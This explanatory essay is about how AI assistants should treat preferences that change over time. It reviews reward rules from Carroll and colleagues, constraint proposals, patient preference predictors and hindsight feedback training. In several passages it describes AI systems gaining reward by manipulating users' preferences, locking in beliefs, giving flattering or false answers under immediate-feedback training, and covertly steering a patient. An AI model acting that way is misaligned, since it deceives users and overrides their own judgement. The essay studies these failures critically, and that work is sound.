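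Scoring by present feelings can lead an AI to do something that the person rejects in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The influenced person gives both options higher scores, so the AI gains by keeping them in that state. Defending this because the person feels better would mean letting the AI serve the person's mood over their preferences.

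### A reluctant poet and eight ways to keep score

Letting a person's first self judge everything, instead of the later self as in Bob's case, can also lead to a bad result. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a character adapted from an example of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

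The eight rules differ mainly in which of the person's states of mind they use to score each step. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score for step t under state of mind θ. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. The verdicts assume that Bob starts as a non-believer and that the AI plans more than two steps ahead, except under the myopic rule.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
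|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | Convert him | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | Σₜ r(θₚ, t), where designers choose θₚ | Depends on θₚ | Depends on θₚ |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ p(θ, t) · r(θ, t), where p(θ, t) is the chance of θ at step t if the AI does nothing | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
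| Constrained | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), but only with policies that do not influence θ | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Unanimous improvement | No single total: the result must be at least as good as inaction by every θ | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the real-time rule, the AI would convert Bob. The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to following this rule, since they count each click as the user makes it.

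### Letting the last self judge

Under the final rule, the AI maximises the score that the person would give to the whole sequence at the end, because people often understand an experience better in hindsight. But the AI can influence the preferences that determine that score. It would convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the objection he had before the video no longer counts. Alice's assistant has the same incentive to soothe her worries about her health.

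The best plan for Derek is for the AI to push him into poetry, keep him there until the last step, and then stop. Poets of his kind dislike having been poets, so the AI stops in time for him to return to his old ambition. The ambitious Derek is delighted to have spent all those years writing poems, even though he hated that life at nearly every moment.

Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge answers after reading them. People may rate an answer that flatters them or hides a weakness above a plain one. The comparison is loose because it depends on counting each word of the answer as a step that might change the reader's mind. If the whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like the myopic rule. Having people judge advice after they know its consequences could correct some of their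 mistakes, but the model would still have an incentive to influence their judgement.

### Holding people to what they wanted at the start

The initial rule ignores later changes in preference. If Bob doesn't believe conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI gains nothing by making him a believer. But if he already believes them, the rule rewards the AI for keeping him a believer. If he begins to doubt the theories, the AI's best policy is to show him more conspiracy content until he believes again.

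Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient valued in his first session might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Asking people again from time to time may not help, because someone the AI has kept in the same state of mind may repeat the old answer.

Lock-in can also happen to a lesser degree when an assistant does update its picture of someone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values gradually adjust to changing circumstances while an assistant pulls them back towards its record of what she used to value. The circumstances change at a steady speed v. At each step the person closes a fraction w of the gap between her values and the ones that would suit her circumstances, and the assistant pulls her a fraction α of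 the way back towards its record. The assistant also updates its record by a fraction λ of the difference from her current values. In the long run her values trail behind her circumstances by:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v / w. In the simulations, α and λ are both 0.1 by default, so the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated its record five times as fast, the lag would be only 20 per cent longer than without the assistant. The difference between the person's values and the assistant's record of them is v / λ, however strongly the assistant pulls. She therefore can't tell whether the assistant is holding her back by judging how well it knows her.

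These numbers are settings in a simulation, not measurements of anyone's behaviour. The model also assumes that some set of values suits the circumstances best, so falling behind is bad by definition. If a society were becoming more cruel, an assistant that slowed its users' adjustment might help them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but their measure of success cannot account for this.

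The obvious remedy is to follow the latest preference, and much technical work now aims to do this. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps an explicit memory of what a user likes and revises outdated entries, such as a favourite drink that has changed. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on simulated users, three-quarters of whom gradually reverse their preferences over three rounds of training and then keep the new ones. The simulation imposes that reversal, so the system only has to detect it. Quick detection is useful if Alice has switched from coffee to tea, but it doesn't protect Bob, because an assistant that had changed his interests would promptly record the new ones and serve them.

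### Choosing one state of mind in advance

Under the privileged rule, designers pick one state of mind and score everything by its preferences. They might choose Bob the non-believer because they think his beliefs are more accurate. The rule works well if they choose well, but they still have to decide for themselves which preferences the AI should serve.

Some philosophers would have an AI serve the preferences people would have in an ideal state of mind that nobody is ever in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect these preferences, because no real person could get into the required state.

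Even if designers choose the judge well, the person may not end up sharing the judge's view. For example, if they privilege Derek's ambition, the best way to satisfy that ambition also causes him to lose it.

### Trying to keep influence out

The natural shifts rule is a compromise between freezing people's preferences and letting the AI change them. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without the AI. If Alice would have stopped worrying about her diet anyway, her more relaxed preferences count from the time she would have stopped, but the assistant gains nothing by making her stop sooner.

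Without the AI's help, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so under this rule the AI pushes him into poetry, as it does under the initial rule. The preferences a person would develop without the AI may also be bad ones. Suppose that, without the AI, Bob's friends would have made him believe in conspiracy theories by next year. The rule would then reward the AI for showing him conspiracy content next year, even if he had in fact lost touch with those friends and still disliked it.

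The constrained rule goes further and forbids the AI to influence the person's state of mind at all. The AI then picks the remaining policy with the best real-time score. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also prevent a good tutor from getting a pupil interested in chemistry. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is inaction.

Under the myopic rule, the AI looks only one step ahead. It has no reason to make Bob a believer, because the gains come later. But it still has a reason to influence people when the gain is immediate. For example, it will keep writing misleading headlines, because they get clicks right away and readers lose trust only later. YouTube looked into longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

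A longer horizon may reward an AI for building habits that take time to form, such as compulsive viewing. No single length is safe for every kind of influence. In one artificial example in the paper, the AI's best policy is to influence the person when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps, but not when it is shorter or longer.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. A video service can look myopic because it picks each recommendation separately, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. But the length of that session also depends on what the service recommends afterwards, and its engineers keep retraining the predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under idealised conditions, repeating this process would eventually produce the same policy as planning for the whole session.

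### Requiring every self to agree

The eighth rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction from every state of mind they could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that cannot be made better from one state of mind without becoming worse from another. The rule extends Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is whether people would approve of a nudge both before and after it.

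Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Once in either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other. But the future cook, the future teacher and the present Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage Taylor towards either career, though the rule gives no reason to prefer one. The rule also avoids comparing how strongly different selves feel, a comparison that caused trouble in Bob's case.

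A rule that requires all of a person's possible selves to agree gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose Bob's AI could block a website full of fabricated news. Bob would be grateful now, but a Bob who believed the news would object, so the AI would have to leave the site alone. In this example, only the AI could make Bob a believer, so he would lose a useful service because of an objection from someone he need never become.

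The rule is not cautious enough in one case. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one, so the rule allows the plan. But the anxious Charlie scores his day at −5, compared with −1 for the original Charlie if left alone.

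The rule doesn't count this loss because each version of Charlie compares only two amounts of water. The anxious version is equally anxious with either amount, so his anxiety cancels out. The rule never compares being calm with being anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, and they list as a limitation that their model cannot directly represent a person's preferences about how their own state of mind should change. Alice's request for help in resisting a change she foresaw was entirely about such a preference.

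### The conspiracy theorist and the gym

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is too tired to welcome it.

These are the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and get Diana moving. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the scores and how they change can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues do not insist that these people are right, since Diana may be entitled to an evening on the sofa. Their argument requires only that two cases with identical numbers could call for different treatment.

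This result is stronger than the failure of any one rule because it also applies to rules nobody has thought of yet. The model leaves out the fact that Bob acquires false beliefs and Diana does not. A richer model could include it, but someone would have to decide which facts to add, and that decision would depend on a view about what makes influence acceptable. The tests of information, reflection and process proposed for adaptive preferences are attempts at such a view, and none of them can be computed from a table of scores.

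### How far the examples reach

Bob, Derek and the others are small, invented cases. They prove that each rule can go wrong, but not how often it would with real people. No real conspiracy video convinces everyone who sees it, and real objections don't have neat numerical values. But Carroll and colleagues also gave the AI perfect knowledge of how a person in each state of mind would score every action. A real assistant would have to learn these scores from what people say and do, so it would have the same problem and could also get the scores wrong.

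The comparison with inaction is harder to carry over to real life. In the model, influence means any difference from how the person's state of mind would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Three of the rules rely on this comparison. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a news feed, because any selection of stories affects readers. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. After Alice has relied on an assistant for five years, nobody can say with confidence what she would have wanted without it.

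Like Pettigrew's formula, the model does not cover the case of a woman who refuses dialysis and dies, unless a designer decides how to score the steps after her death.

Despite all this, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives whose preferences are changing, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without a general theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that AI assistants might do the same.

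### Setting limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers intend. They propose to govern the course of that influence. The AI would try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only by policies that satisfy five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
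- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would regret the whole course of events when looking back from the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the AI moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- Empowerment requires the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

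The most useful addition is a separate variable for beliefs, which Carroll's model includes in the state of mind. It lets an AI treat Bob and Diana differently. Conspiracy content makes Bob's beliefs less accurate, so epistemic integrity rules it out even if he ends up delighted. But an AI can nudge Diana to exercise without misleading her. Epistemic integrity would also stop Alice's assistant from soothing her by playing down the risks of her diet, but not from distracting her from them.

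Other constraints are easier to get around. An assistant could reduce the conflict between Alice's cravings and her concern for her health by helping her stick to her diet, or by wearing down her concern until nothing opposed the cravings. Both would improve her inner coherence. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final rule, because an AI could make Derek miserable for years and restore his ambition just before he looks back. Kanwal and Tran note that their version depends on when the person looks back, and suggest that one could require approval over a longer period.

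Much therefore depends on the limit on influence, which they write as:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some baseline. T is the last step, and designers choose the limits δ and B. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as the rule is written, δ limits how far they are from the baseline at any one step. The rule therefore allows a sudden change if it is small enough.

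The total also counts a lasting change again at every later step. If an assistant teaches a patient to care about how much salt she eats, and this moves her preferences by 0.1 with no further effect, the lesson will have used 10 units of the budget after 100 steps. A lasting improvement would eventually exceed any fixed limit, while a manipulation that wore off might not. Counting only new changes at each step would avoid this, but designers would still have to choose the limit.

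Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. That is fair for cases like Bob's, but they overstate it in suggesting that the rule is trivial. Inaction always passes the test of being no worse than itself, but the rule also excludes any policy that another acceptable policy improves on, so Taylor's AI cannot leave Taylor stuck.

For an educational program, Kanwal and Tran's baseline could be what a human tutor would do instead of inaction. That is easier to observe than a life without the program, and it doesn't treat all teaching as interference. But choosing this baseline means deciding that a tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the limits, and how to measure distances between preferences.

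They also concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. An assistant may have to change a smoker's preferences a great deal to help him at all. An assistant that talked Alice out of her diet could move her preferences just as far, so distance alone would not distinguish the two cases.

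## How well AI can predict later preferences

An assistant can take account of a woman's later view of dialysis only if it can predict that view. Researchers have mostly worked on the related problem of inferring the wishes of patients who can no longer express them. They call a statistical or AI tool that does this a patient preference predictor.

### From surveys to personal models

The idea goes back to 2007, when *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* proposed a database of treatment preferences. A doctor would enter an unconscious patient's characteristics and might learn that 90 per cent of similar people want a breathing tube in that situation. The doctor could share this with the family or, more radically, act on it instead of asking them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a formal proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler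 made in 2014. Large surveys would ask people about their background, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would use these answers to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect the patient's autonomy. The reason given in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* is that treatment should follow from a patient's own values, not from correlations with race, age or income. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a personalised version. It would be a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers.

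The same team, which has not yet finished a prototype, defends the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a man called John wrote in a 1990 email that he was sad that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. If John later lost the capacity to make decisions, the tool could cite this email as a reason for its prediction, and his family could decide how much the email mattered.

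### How well relatives do

A predictor might be useful even if it is often wrong, because surrogates, the people who now decide for patients, are often wrong too. A review of 16 studies, cited in the 2007 proposal, found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers to hypothetical questions 68 per cent of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. It also describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35 per cent of patients and surrogates agreed on end-of-life goals. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that surrogates' median accuracy was 71 per cent, ranging from 33 to 100, for scenarios involving dementia or other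 cognitive impairment.

Such percentages can make surrogates look better at predicting than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered four choices after an imagined stroke, and the surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. The published counts show how often always guessing the majority's answer would have been correct.

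| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates | Always guessing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial with an adaptive design | 49% | 58% |

Guessing would have beaten the surrogates every time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

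κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the first choice, agreement beyond chance was (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the last choice, it was −0.02. These figures support Rid and Wendler's idea, since a survey can find out what most people want and relatives usually can't. But a tool that always gave the more common answer would be wrong about every patient who wanted a less common one.

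Surrogates may also be influenced by what they would want for themselves. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people what a surrogate should choose for an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden illness. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that 39.8 per cent favoured life-sustaining treatment if the patient's mind had been normal before the illness, compared with 21.5 per cent if the patient had dementia. People who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it.

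These respondents judged a short written case rather than deciding for someone they loved. The cases also left out the severity of the dementia and the patient's chance of survival, so some respondents may have assumed that treatment would achieve less for a patient with dementia. That assumption is a weaker reason to oppose treatment the patient has asked for, but even when an advance directive requested treatment, support was 18.6 percentage points lower if the patient had dementia. An AI trained on surrogates' past decisions could learn the same tendency.

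### How accurate the predictors are

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on information likely to be in medical records and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted the participants' answers more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent. That is far better than guessing if the participants were evenly divided, but if 70 per cent wanted resuscitation, predicting that everyone did would be almost as accurate.

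In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could infer a patient's preferences from a few earlier choices. They used 50 synthetic patients, whose answers were generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between pairs of treatments that differed in cost, expected survival, chance of long-term survival and limits on daily life. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy was 53 per cent after five choices and 64 per cent after ten, and then levelled off.

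*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested whether GPT-4 could predict choices about kidney transplants. Each of 605 synthetic patients chose between pairs of kidneys that differed in how long they would work well, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 predicted a missing choice correctly 75.5 per cent of the time from one earlier choice and 80 per cent from five. Newer models may do better. But the researchers gave each synthetic patient fixed preferences drawn from a statistical model, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 could predict how preferences change, for example after a year of illness.

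In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, told an AI agent about the activities they valued, their goals for care and how much pain or cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided whether they would want resuscitation. They saw what the agent, which used GPT-4o, recommended for them only after they had decided.

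Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen and they changed their minds, so it matched their original choice in only 56 cases (75 per cent). Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that high agreement can come from acquiescence or an agreeable model. People may also adopt the agent's phrasing and take on a position they did not originally hold. If so, this would be induced change, and a predictor that persuades people would look more accurate than it was.

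### Whose preference the tools predict

The designers of a preference predictor have to choose what it should predict. The developers of one resuscitation tool wrote on a BMJ blog that they were unsure whether to train it on the instructions in patients' records or on what the patients would have wanted. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* considers a third option, basing a preference predictor on how patients will rate their own quality of life after treatment.

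| Tool | What it learns from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rid and Wendler's proposal | Many people's answers about imagined illnesses | What the patient would have chosen when she last had capacity |
| Earp and colleagues' proposal | The patient's own writing, records and answers | What the patient would have chosen when she last had capacity |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | Older people's survey answers | Whether a similar person says today that they would want resuscitation |
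| GPT-4 in Cheng and colleagues' tests | A synthetic patient's earlier choices | The same synthetic patient's other choices |
| Sim and colleagues' agent | Values and feedback from one session | The person's choice in an imagined scenario that day |
| Tools that predict patient-reported outcomes | Patients' reports after treatment | How a patient will rate her life after treatment |

Only the tools in the last row try to predict something about the person's later self, and they predict a rating, not a preference.

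The other tools mostly learn what people say about conditions they are imagining. If healthy people expect dialysis to be worse than it is, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will reproduce their mistake. John was healthy when he wrote his email imagining life after a severe stroke, so a personalised model that learned from it would accurately reproduce his view at the time, including any error in his forecast.

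Training on patients' answers avoids this problem but changes whose preference the model predicts. For example, suppose 60 per cent of healthy people say they would refuse dialysis, while 90 per cent of people who have been on it for a year want to continue. A model trained on the healthy people would predict that the woman will refuse, and one trained on the patients would predict that she will want to carry on. Both could be accurate, because the first predicts her choice before starting dialysis and the second predicts her choice after a year on it. The 90 per cent figure covers only people who started dialysis and stayed on it, so it is not the chance that a woman who dreads dialysis would come to accept it.

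*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes a patient's preferences about future health conditions from the preferences of the future person. It concedes that AI may be unable to predict changes in preference, but argues that surrogates have the same limitation and that research has not yet shown which does better.

### Checking a prediction when the patient cannot answer

Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can know for certain whether a prediction about an incapacitated patient's preferences is right. She can't be asked, and there may be no record of what she wanted. She can't confirm the decision if she dies, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

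They suggest two substitutes. Researchers can ask people who still have capacity about imagined situations and compare their answers with the predictions. Researchers can also study people about to lose capacity, and compare predictions based on earlier data with what those people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards.

Asking people about imagined situations tests whether the tool can reproduce their present preferences. It cannot reveal errors in their forecasts, because those forecasts are treated as the right answers. Asking them again after recovery could reveal such errors, but if their answers changed, researchers would have to decide which to count as correct. For a patient with dementia, that decision would involve the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser about whether her earlier wishes still bind her, which more data would not settle.

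Other critics point out that patients often predict their own future preferences poorly. Earp and colleagues reply that the tool should be compared with current practice, and that this objection, taken to an extreme, would also invalidate advance directives. That is a reasonable defence of a tool meant to replace a relative's guess about what the patient used to want. But it doesn't help an assistant that needs to know what someone will want later, because a better record of her present wishes doesn't predict her later ones.

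### Forecasting people's answers years later

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's later survey answers from their earlier ones. It used a survey that questioned the same Americans six times between 1986 and 2019. Given a person's answers from earlier rounds, the best of 35 models predicted an answer from 2019 correctly 65 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power in training, and that accuracy would not rise above about 77 per cent.

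Those estimates are for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The models were also far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so we can infer little from the results about what the best AI can do now.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure of how well a model predicts change. If 60 per cent of people gave the same answer in 2019 as in the previous round, a rule that always predicted no change would be right 60 per cent of the time and would miss every change. To advise the woman about dialysis, an assistant would need to know how often a model is right about people who did change, and how often it predicts a change that doesn't happen. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), GPT-4o predicted people's opinions moderately well from their opinions on unrelated subjects, but both sets of opinions came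 from the same survey, so the study did not test predictions of change over time.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the life histories of Germans in a long-running panel study. It used data from 65,606 people and kept a fifth of them aside for testing. Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event, such as a marriage or a diagnosis, 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the best conventional method. The model was much better at timing, and got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent.

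In another task, the model estimated people's life satisfaction from the events in their lives, and its estimates reproduced the average fall after a diagnosis. The model's input already included the diagnosis, so this was not a forecast, and an average fall doesn't show how one patient will feel. The model also produces a single life story instead of a range of possible ones with probabilities. Liu and colleagues consider it critical to fix this before anyone uses such a model for individual decisions.

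None of these studies recorded what treatment people wanted, predicted how their wishes would change, and then surveyed them again after they became ill. An assistant could tell the woman how other patients came to feel about dialysis, but this research gives it no basis for saying she will change her mind.

### Judging advice after its consequences

Companies often train assistants on ratings that people give straight after a conversation, so people have to predict how the advice will turn out. A shopper who has just heard that a television has everything she wants will probably give a high rating, whether or not it is true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight feedback instead. Someone judges the advice only after the user has acted on it and a second AI model has simulated what happens next.

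In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are:

immediate value = Σ b(w) · U(w; θ)

hindsight value = Σ p(w) · U(w; θ)

Here w is an outcome and U is how good it is for a user with preferences θ. The probability b(w) is how likely the user thinks that outcome is after talking to the assistant, and p(w) is how likely it is in the simulation. Say a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant's false claims leave her 90 per cent sure that the set is suitable, its immediate value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the simulation shows that it is unsuitable, its hindsight value is −1. Hindsight value depends on p(w), which exaggerating cannot change, so the assistant no longer gains by misleading her about the product.

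Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. For each task, they trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, using a larger model to simulate the customers and outcomes. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the actual value of the advice, while training on hindsight feedback raised both. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate feedback gave the false answer that two televisions had it, while a model trained on hindsight feedback gave the answer that none did.

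They then ran a shopping experiment with 200 people, half of whom used each kind of assistant. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirements and could keep or return it, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying something unsuitable as −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and less if the buyer paid more than necessary.

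| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they could not be used to tell that one assistant was leading people into bad purchases. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct mistaken expectations when the facts are easy to check, as they were here because the researchers had a table of every product's features. A simulation of life on dialysis would need evidence about patients. If it relied on healthy people's expectations instead, it would repeat their forecast errors. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation it cannot influence, but the simulation can still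 be wrong. They also acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events may need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

Nobody's goals changed in these experiments. The researchers told participants what to look for, such as an 8K screen, and θ is the same in both formulas. A simulated year on dialysis could correct the woman's forecast. But if the year would also change what she values, someone has to decide whether to judge the year by the values she held before it or after it. Hindsight feedback does not settle this, and letting her later self decide brings back the problem with the final rule, under which an AI gains by changing the person who will judge it.

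The same problem could arise in a shop if an assistant persuaded a customer that nobody needs an 8K screen and then sold her a cheaper television. She would be satisfied both at the checkout and a month later, so hindsight feedback would reward the assistant for changing what she wanted.

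## What an assistant should do with a wish it expects to change

The woman with failing kidneys has asked her assistant for a document refusing dialysis. The assistant has evidence that people expect dialysis to be worse than patients find it, but it can't reliably predict whether she will change her mind by next year.

### Five possible responses

The assistant could draft the refusal without comment, or tell her the evidence before drafting it. It could suggest that she wait or set a date to review her decision. It could decline to help. It could also steer her towards dialysis without saying so, for example by describing contented patients at length and giving the alternatives a single line.

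| Response | What it assumes about her authority | What it assumes about the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the refusal without comment | The decision is hers, and so is the job of finding out about dialysis | It is irrelevant or too unreliable to mention |
| Tell her the evidence, then draft it | The decision is hers | It is reliable enough to be worth hearing |
| Suggest a delay or a review date | The decision is hers, but today's answer may not be her settled one | Her wish may change soon enough for waiting to help |
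| Decline | The assistant may withhold help for her own good | It is reliable enough about her in particular to justify this |
| Steer her without saying so | The assistant may decide for her | It is so reliable that nobody needs to check it |

If the assistant drafts a polished refusal without comment or questions, she may think it agrees with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, mention that people often took neutral replies from an AI as approval.

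If the assistant declined to help, she could still refuse dialysis by telling her doctor. She would mainly lose help in explaining herself, and she might hide her reasons the next time she asked. An assistant can have good reasons to decline other than a prediction that her wish will change, such as signs that a relative is dictating her messages or that she is too confused to follow the conversation.

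Covert steering is the hardest response to defend. The patient can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about. And if she came to want dialysis, nobody could tell whether the assistant had predicted the change correctly or caused it.

### The argument for informing without overriding

The case for telling her the evidence and then doing as she asks has five premises:

1. While the woman has mental capacity, she has the authority to accept or refuse dialysis.
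2. Her refusal depends at least partly on a prediction of what dialysis would be like.
3. People who have never been on dialysis often get that prediction wrong, and the assistant has evidence of how they do.
4. Without that evidence, she is less able to decide by her own standards.
5. The evidence does not show that she would come to prefer dialysis, or that such a preference would outrank the one she has now.

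The assistant should therefore offer her the evidence, and if she still wants the refusal, it should help her write it.

This argument depends mainly on her authority to decide. That authority comes from medical ethics and law, which let a competent patient refuse treatment even for poor reasons. Because she has it, the assistant doesn't need a theory of how to weigh her present and future selves. Someone who doubts that her authority extends this far could still accept the conclusion because the forecast is weak. If AI became much better at predicting people's later preferences, that second reason would no longer apply, and the argument would depend on her authority alone.

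The assumption most likely to be false is that she is making a prediction. Some refusals, like that of the man who did not want "all that garbage", are mostly about how a life should end. The assistant can find out whether hers is by asking what she dreads. If she doesn't want her last years to revolve around a hospital, figures about patients' moods are irrelevant, though she may want to know that some people have dialysis at home.

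She may also say she doesn't want to hear any of this. People can decide how much they want to know, so the assistant should then tell her only that there is evidence that might surprise her, and that she can ask for it at any time.

### Objections to informing

An assistant that gives her evidence still influences her, because it chooses which studies to mention, in what order and in what words. A disclaimer doesn't cancel the effect. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people read advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less, but its advice changed their judgements just as much.

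This is a good objection to the idea that information is neutral. But staying silent also affects her decision, because it leaves a probable mistake in place. Since the assistant can't avoid influencing her, it should influence her in ways she can see and check. It can give her figures for both conservative management and dialysis, say who took part in each study, and tell her that most patients don't stay miserable but some do. It should also stop once she has understood. Hearing about contented patients every day for a month would be pressure, even if every story were accurate.

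A second objection is that group averages may not fit her. She may be older or in more pain than the patients studied, or know that she has always coped badly with routine. This is a stronger reason not to override her than not to inform her. If she knows the findings, she can compare herself with those patients, whereas an assistant that acted on the average would ignore the differences.

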